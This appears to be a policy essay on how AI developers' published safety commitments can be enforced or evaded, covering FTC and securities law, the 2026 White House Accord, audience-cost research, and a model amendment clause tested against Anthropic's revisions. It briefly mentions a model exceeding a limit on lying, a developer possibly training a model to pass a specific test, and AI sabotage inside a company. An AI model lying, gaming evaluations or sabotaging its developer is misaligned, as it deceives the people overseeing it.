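Even without a contract, a company can face legal consequences for what it tells the public. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices, including false or misleading statements that matter to a reasonable consumer's choices. After seven AI companies made safety pledges at the White House in 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), a law firm's commentary, argued that the FTC could enforce them. The agency had already acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules on data transfers and advertising. The commentary also pointed out that the FTC judges the overall impression a statement leaves, so vague wording doesn't always protect a company.

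In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner were alarmed that an FTC official had reportedly taken the same view, because they thought it would make a voluntary pledge compulsory. But this kind of enforcement only requires a company to tell the truth. The table shows the likely position of a developer that states on its website that an outside laboratory checks every model before release.

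| What the developer does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Releases an unchecked model and leaves the statement up | The statement is false |
| Makes the promise while already planning to break it | Deceptive, but hard to prove |
| Changes its policy but keeps the promise in its advertising | The advertising is false |
| Announces that checks have ended, then releases a model | Usually no false statement |

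The last row is an amendment, which consumer law does little to prevent. The main exception concerns people who have already relied on the old promise. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share its customers' personal data and then changed its privacy policy to allow sharing of data it already held. A company still holds such data after its policy changes, so the old promise can still apply to it. A red line on future models has no close equivalent to that data, though a customer who paid for a year's service because of the promise might have a claim.

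It is also uncertain whether a red line matters to consumers in the legal sense, since somebody choosing a chatbot may never have thought about its developer's rules on pathogens. The wording of a company's claim matters too, because it is much harder to disprove that a company is working towards a commitment than that it is meeting one. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a public page last updated in July 2026, describes how the company is "meeting and working towards" its commitments.

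The FTC began testing some of these questions in October 2026. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that Anthropic warned the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. The FTC is looking for possible consumer protection violations, and neither report suggests that it objects to a developer openly loosening its framework.

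If the FTC finds deception, it generally can't fine a company for a first offense under Section 5. It usually obtains an order, often lasting twenty years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. An order about safety claims would be harder for a developer to change than its own policy, but the FTC can withdraw one. In December 2025, the agency set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. It adopted the reasoning of its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the order.

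Consumer law could even discourage some safeguards. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says that, under a policy statement the FTC proposed in 2026, changing a model's outputs in ways users don't expect might count as deception if the company doesn't adequately disclose it. A developer that adds a filter would therefore be safer announcing it. The law firm thinks the proposal could create uncertainty for companies with their own responsible-AI commitments.

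### What changes when a developer lists its shares

Now that Anthropic is listed, its investors can sue over false statements that affected the price they paid. For most statements, they must show that the company intended to mislead them or was reckless. But Anthropic can be liable for an important falsehood in its registration statement, the document a company files to sell its shares, even if the falsehood was an honest mistake. The legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

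Courts judge that document by what was true when it took effect, so a later change of policy doesn't make it false. Investors also struggle to sue over broad statements of principle. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was violating it, treating the code as a set of aspirations. A dated, specific claim, such as "an outside laboratory checked this model", would be much easier to sue over.

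Securities law rewards companies for warning investors about risks as well as for being accurate. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, including a warning that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. An investor who read that warning can hardly claim that Anthropic guaranteed adequate safeguards. The State of AI, a commentary site, said that frank warnings would give the company's opponents material to use against it, while mild ones might contradict what its own staff have said.

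These lawsuits also compensate people for a fall in the share price. If a developer drops an expensive red line and its shares rise, investors have no loss to recover. They are more likely to sue if the company keeps a red line that they didn't know would be expensive. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second kind of prospectus covering those risks.

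Listed companies must disclose certain amendments to their top executives' code of ethics, and certain waivers of it, within four business days. This rule would be worth copying: a developer could promise to disclose waivers of its red lines just as quickly.

Liability for the harm itself would depend less on what the company had promised. If a model helped someone cause a disaster, deleting a red line the week before wouldn't necessarily protect the developer, and might be evidence of carelessness. Khan thinks the other duties in OpenAI's proposed federal framework would get their force from this kind of liability, but the proposal states it only as a general principle.

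### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
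- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies set deadlines for these steps, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

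None of the four layers names a capability at which a company must stop, so none is a red line. The closest is a statement that companies should ensure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An auditor could report that a control had failed, and the board committee would then be responsible for getting it fixed. But a company could loosen its framework and still have all four layers.

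As a promise to a government, the Accord is very easy to escape. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company could withdraw by announcement, and the president could excuse a company without a vote, notice or published explanation. He has little obvious reason to insist on restraint. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start".

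The 2023 pledges were to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Reports of the Accord mention no end point, only that turning it into law may eventually make sense. The task force that agreed the dates had 120 days for its work when it adopted its charter on October 15, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in mid-February, about two weeks after the last deadline. Unless the administration extends it or names a successor, it is unclear who would notice a missed audit.

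Outsiders might not learn of a private waiver either. In September a coalition of advocates had to ask the administration to publish a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and to develop it openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, also chairs the FTC, which gives him some leverage because a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor could face a deception case. But this makes him one of the officials best placed to punish a false claim, and he belongs to an administration that wants the Accord to look like a success.

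The auditors' contracts may matter more than the Accord itself. The companies are due to sign them by the end of December. Listed companies that change their financial auditor must disclose the change within four business days and report certain disagreements with the auditor. They must also ask the departing auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with their account, and file that letter publicly. A developer could put the same terms in its safety auditor's contract. It could still dismiss an auditor that objected, but it would have to do so publicly.

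## Relying on reputation to hold a company to its word

Requiring a developer to make any dismissal of its safety auditor public protects a red line only if the publicity harms the company. Political scientists call this harm an audience cost, meaning the penalty an audience imposes on someone who backs down from a public commitment. Most published red lines have no other outside enforcement.

### Fearon's model

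The theory comes from the study of international crises. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models two governments in a public confrontation. At each moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses whatever the dispute was about and also incurs an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on. If that cost grows large enough, the leader would rather fight than back down. Leaders therefore have a reason not to bluff in public, which makes their public threats more believable.

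The audience cost is only the extra loss a developer suffers because it made the promise. Suppose a developer could earn $40 million by releasing a model without an outside check. It would lose $20 million of business from customers who dislike unchecked models, whether or not it had promised a check, and breaking a promise would cost it another $30 million. Skipping the check would therefore gain the company $20 million if it had made no promise but lose it $10 million if it had, so the company that made the promise does the check.

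If skipping the check becomes worth $60 million, reputation is no longer enough to make the company keep its promise. In Fearon's model, the penalty for backing down rises during a crisis, but the gain from crossing a red line often rises too, as AI models become more valuable.

Fearon assumed that audiences punish leaders who back down. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, notes that later researchers have struggled to explain why audiences would do this. It is similarly unclear why a developer's customers would punish a broken promise. A bank that switches to a worse model in protest has to work with that model, and its departure alone probably won't change the developer's decision.

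### What the experiments found

Michael Tomz, a political scientist, tested the theory in a 2007 survey experiment. Participants read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to send troops and then didn't. Approval was 16 points lower after the empty threat. Of the participants who explained their disapproval, 72% objected to the president saying one thing and doing another.

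A red line is a promise not to do something, so a closer comparison is a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested both this case and the reverse, in which a president threatens to join a war and then stays out. They recruited 2,226 Americans online and randomly assigned them to six groups. In some groups, the president justified the change by citing new information, and military experts agreed.

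| What the president did | Approval | Approval for the same outcome with no broken word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 51% | −22 points |
| The same, citing new information | 65% | 51% | +14 points |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 53% | −12 points |
| The same, citing new information | 51% | 53% | −2 points |

The president was penalized about half as much for breaking a promise to stay out as for making an empty threat, and a good excuse removed nearly all of the penalty. The remaining two points could easily be due to chance. If an excuse worked equally well for the developer in the example, the $30 million penalty would fall to $5 million and skipping the check would be profitable again.

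Other experiments also found that excuses help leaders who back down. Levendusky and Horowitz's 2012 study, which introduced the new-information test, found 39% approval for a president who threatened force and then backed down citing new information, compared with 33% for one who never got involved. That difference wasn't statistically significant. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a 2019 study, found that justifying a retreat reduced the loss of public approval for both Trump and Obama.

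People may even come up with the excuse themselves. When the president gave no reason, participants were more likely to assume that new information had prompted a decision to join a war than a decision to stay out of one. Levy and colleagues also suspect that many people understood "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". A developer that wants its red line to bind should therefore state how long it lasts and what would justify changing it.

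These experiments measured opinions of a hypothetical president. They didn't test companies, and saying in a survey that you disapprove is much easier than giving up a product you use every day.

### Evidence from real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

- Leaders avoid threats that would clearly commit them.
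- The public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said.
- The public cares about national honor whether or not the leader has made a threat.
- Authoritarian opponents don't understand the threat in the way the theory requires.

The first two reasons apply directly to AI companies. The first is that leaders who want to back down can argue that an event wasn't the kind their threat covered, or that they are dealing with it by other means. xAI argued the former when it exempted a coding model from its limit on lying, and OpenAI argued the latter when it stopped tracking persuasion under its framework. The second reason suggests that a customer who thinks a new model is safe enough won't much mind that its developer once promised not to release it.

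The historian Marc Trachtenberg also studied past crises and argued that leaders avoid limiting their own options, and that opponents take little notice when they do limit them. Slantchev replies that leaders would have no reason to avoid public commitments if they could break them without consequences. He also cites an example from Trachtenberg's article. In 1911 Germany's foreign secretary deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and the government suffered heavy political damage at home when it had to settle for less.

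Slantchev's reply suggests a more favorable reading of the cautious wording in safety frameworks. Anthropic is careful to say that its safety goals are not hard commitments, which makes little sense unless it expects to suffer for breaking one. But this also means that reputation can lead a company to promise less instead of doing more.

### What changes when a company makes the promise

Unlike a president, whose voters can all punish a broken promise at the same election, a company answers to several audiences that want different things. Some of them gain when it drops a red line. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their scaling policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing providers who pay for training would not accept commitments that reduce their returns. Gallagher quotes the prediction as one that came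 true.

Another difference is that a company can edit its policy and leave only the new text on its main page, which a president can't do with a speech.

For reputation to hold a company to a red line, four things have to go right.

| What has to happen | What can prevent it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The promise is clear enough to break | Vague wording | OpenAI called its own rule ambiguous when critics said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't comply |
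| People notice the change | An edit that the company doesn't announce or explain | Anthropic's summary of version 2.1 left out a promise it had dropped |
| The people who notice care | A good excuse, or low expectations from the start | Anthropic argued that rivals would race ahead if it paused |
| They can make the company pay | They have no good alternative, or they benefit from the change | A customer wants the model that the red line would have held back |

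Vague wording also makes the later steps harder. If nobody can tell whether a company has changed a rule or only clarified it, journalists have no simple story to write, and the company can defend itself with a much weaker excuse.

Employees probably have the most power to punish a developer for breaking its word, because they are hard to replace. OpenAI's staff showed this power in 2023, though they used it to bring back their chief executive, not to defend a safety rule. Potential recruits have some of the same power, but a company may never find out why a good candidate didn't apply.

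### Redlines, changelogs and trackers

In law, a redline is a copy of a document with the changes marked, and is unrelated to a red line. Redlines and changelogs help people notice a change only if somebody reads them. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define later safety levels in advance. Nearly two months later, when Claude Opus 4 came out, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* brought the change to wider attention. The freelance journalist who wrote the article later added a clarification that Anthropic's version history didn't highlight the change but linked to a redline that discussed it. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but the disclosure was so easy to miss that the change could still look secret.

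Independent trackers save others from having to do this reading themselves. The Midas Project runs one called Watchtower, which records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The group also asks companies for explanations, as it did with Google over Deep Think. This put Google's changing answers on record, but Google kept the model available.

Watchtower also tracked xAI, which published its full framework six months after its own deadline. The coding model had exceeded xAI's limit on lying, but a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. Publicity may have made xAI take its limit more seriously, xAI may have trained the model to pass this particular test, or the result may be a coincidence.

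A much simpler tracker can just record whether companies have published what they promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. By March 2025, METR's index listed twelve published frameworks and named six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had signed the pledge but not yet published one, so anyone could see who was late. METR doesn't rate the quality of the frameworks in the index, and it warns readers not to treat a listing as an endorsement.

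None of these tools can detect a secret waiver, because the text stays the same. Outsiders depend on staff to report it, and Anthropic has a policy against retaliation for such reports.

### What followed Anthropic's rewrite

The best test so far is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. The promise was well known, the company announced the change itself, and many people cared.

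News outlets reported the change at once. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* appeared the next day and led with the end of the pledge. It also repeated Anthropic's reason, that a lone company shouldn't bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead", and reported that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed a similar concern. Snyder and Borghard observe that leaders escape blame more easily when their opponents help them save face. AI companies have a reason to do this for each other, since each may want the same excuse later.

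**Safety researchers and staff.** The strongest criticism came from people who had followed the policy for years. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Another commenter said the change broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who promised what.

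Some of Anthropic's critics had expected the company to weaken its commitments. One was more disappointed by Karnofsky's view of regulation than by the change. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Breaking a promise hurts a company's reputation less if people already doubted the promise, so each broken promise may make the next one easier to break.

Candor also helped Anthropic. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though critical of the company, gives it credit for being candid. As in the experiments, giving a reason probably limited the damage.

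Anthropic's staff did not visibly revolt. The company may still have lost recruits or some of its employees' trust in management, but outsiders can't measure that.

**Customers and investors.** No large customer or investor appears to have left publicly because of the rewrite. Gallagher reported soon afterwards that Anthropic's annualized revenue was close to $20 billion, and in November investors bought its shares on the stock market. The company might still have grown faster without the change. Most customers had little reason to object, because they were paying for a capable model and the pause promise protected the public.

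Anthropic hasn't restored the promise in any of the four versions since.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

That same week, Anthropic kept a different promise under much more direct pressure. On the day version 3.0 came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to drop the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic accepted most other military uses of Claude and had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, but Amodei publicly refused to drop the two limits.

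President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department's supply-chain label also restricted military contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the department. Anthropic sued and told the court it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

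Anthropic also gained from refusing. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, and employees of Google and OpenAI supported the company in court. OpenAI agreed to its own contract with the department on the Friday of the deadline, but added wording against domestic surveillance within days, after users and staff complained. Amodei and Trump both signed the White House Accord seven months later, so Anthropic's breach with the government wasn't permanent.

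The conditions for an audience cost were much better here than for the pause promise. Anyone could understand the two limits, and the public deadline meant Anthropic couldn't drop them quietly. Many users and employees cared about surveillance and weapons. Anthropic would also have had trouble citing new information as an excuse, because the government's threat was public.

Another difference is that the military limits put one important customer at risk, while a pause could have put Anthropic behind its rivals with every customer. The dispute therefore shows that a company will sometimes accept a large loss to keep a published limit, but not that Anthropic would accept the loss a pause might bring.

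It's also hard to know how much concern for its reputation influenced Anthropic's refusal. Amodei may have refused because he believed the two uses were wrong, whatever anyone else thought. The government was also an audience, the most powerful one, and it punished Anthropic for keeping its word.

### Scoring companies on their promises

Researchers have also tried to measure whether AI companies keep their promises in general. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the White House's commitments in 2023 and 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator if it had published enough evidence by December 31, 2024 to show it had met it.

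| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Average company | 54% |
| Highest, OpenAI | 83% |
| Lowest, Apple | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some may have had good security they preferred not to describe, and others hardly developed models. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Because the researchers counted only what companies published about themselves, the scores measure disclosure at least as much as behavior. Readers also can't tell from the scores whether a company acted because of its promise, since it might have run the same tests anyway.

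Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. Both would make a broken promise easier to see. But a bad score can hurt a company's reputation only if people notice it, and few iPhone buyers will have known or cared that Apple scored 13%.

The scores are now almost two years old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites, concluded that the effectiveness of safety frameworks remained uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. The Midas Project's 2026 cases are more recent, but they come from a tracker that looks for problems, so they don't show how often companies keep their promises.

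### Has reputation ever stopped a revision?

Reputation is arguably the only constraint that has worked so far. OpenAI's chief executive could have rewritten its cyber red line when Astra reached it, but the company stopped some work instead. Anthropic could have waived its military limits at any time. No supermajority rule, trustees' veto or private contract is publicly known to have stopped a developer from crossing a red line. But OpenAI had other reasons to slow down, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and both companies' leaders may have acted out of conviction.

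The argument against relying on reputation is that it has never been shown to stop a change to a safety framework that management wanted. Anthropic loosened its policy in 20 places over 21 months and doesn't appear to have withdrawn any of those changes because of criticism. At most, critics got it to clarify its wording. Reputation may have prevented other changes, since managers who expect an outcry may never propose them. Outsiders can't count those cases, so the public record probably understates reputation's effect.

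A leaked draft from October 2026 gave critics a rare chance to object before a text was final. Anthropic had written a bill on AI safety, and advocates who saw it complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company then promised to revise it. The bill was a proposed law rather than a red line, and a promise to revise a draft is easy to make. But once a company has adopted a looser rule and released a model under it, reversing the rule means admitting a mistake and perhaps withdrawing the model. Critics therefore have a better chance of changing a company's mind if they see a rule while it is still a draft.

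## Drafting an amendment clause and testing it against evasion

A company that wants critics to see its drafts has to promise to publish them. The model clause below includes that promise and is written for a company with seven directors and an independent trust with five trustees. It combines the approval rules, notice period and outside review suggested so far, but it still has gaps.

### A model clause

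1. A change loosens this framework if it permits something the old text forbade or removes a required safeguard. The proposer must label each change separately. Any two directors or trustees can relabel a change as a loosening, and a doubtful change counts as one.
2. Four of the seven directors can adopt any change that isn't a loosening.
3. A loosening needs the votes of five directors. If it would let any model past a red line, it also needs the votes of three of the five trustees. Not voting has the same effect as voting no.
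4. The company must publish a proposed loosening at least 60 days before the directors vote, with the old and new wording, its reasons, and the number of current and planned models the change affects. If the wording changes, the 60 days start again, unless the outside reviewer certifies that the new wording is stricter. A proposal lapses after 120 days.
5. An outside reviewer, chosen with the trustees' approval, gets the full draft and the models' names on the day of publication. The reviewer has 30 days to publish a report, and management has 15 more to publish a reply. The directors can't vote until management has replied.
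6. Four directors and three trustees can suspend a rule for up to 75 days if the reviewer confirms that it rests on a faulty test, or if following it would endanger people outside the company. Lost revenue and a rival's launch are not grounds.
7. No change or suspension takes effect until the company has published it, with the votes for and against.

The model clause's rule that two people can relabel a change resembles one in Anthropic's policy. Under that policy, a risk report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks it is, so the most cautious of them decides. The model clause requires two people, which stops a single stubborn director from sending minor edits such as spelling corrections through the slow route.

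### One loosening, day by day

In this invented timeline, a company won't release any model that correctly answers 50 or more of the 100 questions on a virology test. It then finds that 12 of the questions have leaked online. Because models may have memorized the answers, it proposes raising the limit to 60.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company publishes the draft and its reasons, and discloses that the change affects two planned models. The reviewer gets their names and test results. |
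| 9 | A virologist outside the company writes to the directors and suggests deleting the leaked questions instead. |
| 30 | The reviewer publishes a report that confirms the leak and supports the virologist's idea. |
| 45 | Management agrees and publishes new wording, with a limit of 44 on the remaining 88 questions. The reviewer certifies that this is stricter than the first draft, so the 60 days keep running. |
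| 60 | Six directors vote for the change and one votes against. |
| 62 | Four of the five trustees vote for it. |
| 63 | The company publishes the new text and both votes, and the new limit takes effect. |

The virologist's version is better because it fixes only the fault. A model that answered all 12 leaked questions and 46 of the others would score 58, so the first draft would have let the company release it. Under the final version, the model would score 46 out of 88 and stay blocked. If the company couldn't wait until day 63, it could ask for a suspension once the reviewer had confirmed the leak.

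### Five ways round the clause

In his commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they could never risk adopting strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event. A clause like this one raises the bar only for openly changing the text, not for ignoring the threshold in other ways.

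**Reinterpreting a test.** Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how a small change in a baseline can change a test's result. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to reach double its baseline rate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of that report. If the baseline were 2% lower, the same progress would be 2.01 times the baseline. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold, so this isn't evidence of bad faith, but whoever picks the baseline could decide the result.

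Outsiders can spot a strained reading when a reviewer with access to the same data disagrees with the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Outsiders also need to be able to find the company's disclosures. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

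The clause therefore needs another sentence: "A new reading of a rule is a loosening if it lets a model proceed, and the company must publish every such reading on its policy page." The stricter reading would apply until the vote. The reviewer should have to certify that it is reasonable before it applies, so that critics can't block releases with far-fetched readings.

A company could evade the clause by **granting repeated waivers**. Each waiver suspends a safeguard for at most 75 days, but nothing in the model clause prevents the company from granting another as soon as one ends. Five in a row would last more than a year. The company has to publish each waiver, so the pattern would be easy to see, but publication alone wouldn't stop it. The rising majorities suggested earlier for renewals would help, and so would a cap of 150 days in any two years. The cap should apply to each safeguard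 rather than each model, because otherwise the company could restart the count by suspending the same safeguard for a new model.

**Moving a duty into a recommendation** means it no longer binds the company, even if the wording hardly changes. In Anthropic's current policy, one column lists what "we will" do and the next lists what "a frontier developer should" do. For some risks, Anthropic also states in the first column that it expects to meet the standard in the second but can't guarantee it. A reader can find such changes by searching the old text for "we will" and "we commit" and checking what happened to each promise. The amendment clause can cover them by defining a loosening to include any change that turns a duty into a goal, an expectation, a recommendation or a duty to report.

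When a company replaces the whole document, a marked-up comparison is mostly crossed-out text, and a dropped promise is easy to miss. Smaller changes are much easier to itemize. For example, a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers each policy change since the previous report. When the British Parliament combines several old acts into a new one, lawyers prepare a table of destinations, which shows where each old provision has gone. A developer could publish the same kind of table with the draft, under a rule that any old duty missing from the table stays in force. Withdrawing the framework altogether should count as loosening every rule in it.

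**Replacing the approvers.** If the clause requires five votes from a board of seven, the company could expand the board to eleven, making five votes less than half. The clause should instead require five sevenths of all seats, which would be eight out of eleven. A company could also replace a reluctant trustee halfway through the notice period. Outsiders who knew that a proposal was pending would see this in the company's announcements of appointments. The clause could restart the 60-day notice period when a director or trustee joins or leaves, but it should do so only once per proposal. Otherwise, opponents could stall the proposal by resigning one after another.

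### Why the amendment rule needs its own protection

The quickest way to evade the clause takes two votes. Four directors first repeal the amendment clause, arguing that a notice period isn't a safeguard, so removing it doesn't count as loosening the rules. The next day, the same four vote to loosen the red line.

Constitutional lawyers have long argued about whether Article V of the US Constitution could be used in a similar way. Article V requires three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, thought that a rule like this could not authorize a change to itself. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, presents the argument as a deduction, which for Article V would go like this:

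1. An amendment is valid only if three quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three quarters of the states ratify a new Article V that requires only two thirds.
3. Therefore an amendment is valid if two thirds of the states ratify it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, and a valid deduction from consistent premises can't contradict any of them. Ross decided that the new rule must get its authority from an unwritten rule above the constitution, but then nobody could ever change that higher rule. H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, replied that some rules can refer to themselves without any problem. Suber accepts that the contradiction is real but thinks it does no legal harm, because rules become law when officials and the public accept them as law. He found that 47 of the 50 states had used their amendment clauses to change those same clauses.

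Article V has never been formally amended, although some of its original limits expired in 1808, as Suber notes in *Attempts to Amend the Federal Amendment Clause*. The one remaining limit is that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Article V doesn't expressly protect that limit from repeal, so some lawyers think three quarters of the states could repeal it first and then take away a state's equal vote, though nobody has tried this. Others reply that the limit would then be pointless, so it must be implicitly protected from repeal.

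A company can avoid this argument by adding one sentence: "Any change to this clause, or to a definition it uses, must follow the procedure for loosening a red line." Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives a stricter formula, "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended." A total ban like that goes too far for a safety framework, and Suber argues that courts usually approve changes to supposedly unchangeable rules anyway.

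The protection also has to cover other documents that determine who can change the clause. Suber describes a "see-saw" method for systems with two ways of making amendments, in which people use the first to change the second and then the second to change the first. Suppose changing the clause in a company's charter requires the trustees' consent, but the founders can amend the trust agreement. The founders could give themselves the power to appoint trustees, and the new trustees could then consent to changing the charter. The trust agreement therefore needs protection at least as strong as the charter's. None of this wording helps much if the clause is only in a board policy.

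#### Amendment and dismemberment

Some changes are so large that calling them amendments is misleading. Mazo (2020) reviews the theory of constitutional scholar Richard Albert, who judges a change by its content rather than the procedure used to make it. For Albert, an amendment must have the proper subject, authority, scope and purpose, and a change that alters a constitution's essential features is a "dismemberment". His examples include the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, an institution the original US Constitution had protected. A dismemberment can therefore be a great improvement, but Albert thinks constitutions should have a separate procedure for it.

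This distinction explains why an amendment clause needs as much protection as the red lines. Replacing "with the approval of three trustees" with "after consulting the trustees" alters only a few words, but it changes who controls every limit in the document. Scholars can disagree about which features of a constitution are essential, but a company can settle most of that question for its own document by listing the essential features in advance, such as the red lines, the duty to stop, the amendment clause and the rules for choosing approvers.

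### Running two real revisions through the clause

The following scenario is hypothetical. It assumes that the repaired clause was in force at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, in a place where four directors couldn't repeal it, and that the company had seven directors and five trustees. It also assumes that Anthropic gave notice of each revision on the day it actually announced that revision, and that every vote took place as soon as the clause allowed. The votes are invented because Anthropic hasn't published how its directors voted or what its trustees advised.

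| Assumed votes | Version 2.2 (insiders) | Version 3.0 (pause promise) |
|---|---|---|
| Directors and trustees all support management | Takes effect July 13, 2025 instead of May 14 | Loosenings take effect April 25, 2026 instead of February 24 |
| Three trustees insist on a condition | The exclusion applies only while few employees can reach the model weights | The promise ends, but the board and trust must approve each release above a set capability |
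| Only two trustees support the change | The old security standard stays | The pause promise stays, with its old exception for reckless rivals |

#### Version 2.2

The change narrowed the security standard that Claude Opus 4 would soon have to meet. If Anthropic already met the old standard, the change made no difference to that model. If it didn't, the change let the model past a red line, and the clause would have given the trustees a vote. Anthropic would have had to tell the reviewer whether it already met the old standard, which is probably the most useful information the clause would have revealed.

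The reviewer could also have asked how many employees could steal a model. Anthropic also argued that the danger from AI that automates research comes mainly from a model committing sabotage inside the company, so preventing theft would do little to reduce it. The reviewer might have agreed that preventing theft does little about sabotage and still wanted protection against a stolen model.

Anthropic would have had to give notice by March 23 for the new standard to apply to Opus 4 at launch. It couldn't have used the emergency exception merely to protect the launch date.

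#### Version 3.0

Under the clause, the new risk reports and the other tightenings could have started on February 24, while the original pause promise and the other rules being loosened would have stayed in force for at least 60 more days. A table of destinations would have shown that nuclear and radiological weapons had disappeared from the policy, and the company would have had to give a reason. Readers could also have pointed out unclear passages before the text was final.

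The wait would probably have affected at least one model. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, when the old threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work would still have applied. Claude Opus 4.6 had been a close call, and Mowshowitz describes the jump from that model to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of progress. So Anthropic would have had to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold and, if so, document how it had dealt with the risks from misalignment.

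In Albert's terms, version 2.2 looks like an amendment and version 3.0 like a dismemberment, since the duty to stop was arguably the policy's main feature. The first row of the table still seems the most likely outcome for both, since Anthropic's board approved both revisions and no trustee is publicly known to have objected. The clause would then have produced two delays, two outside reports and a fuller public explanation.

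### A checklist for any proposed clause

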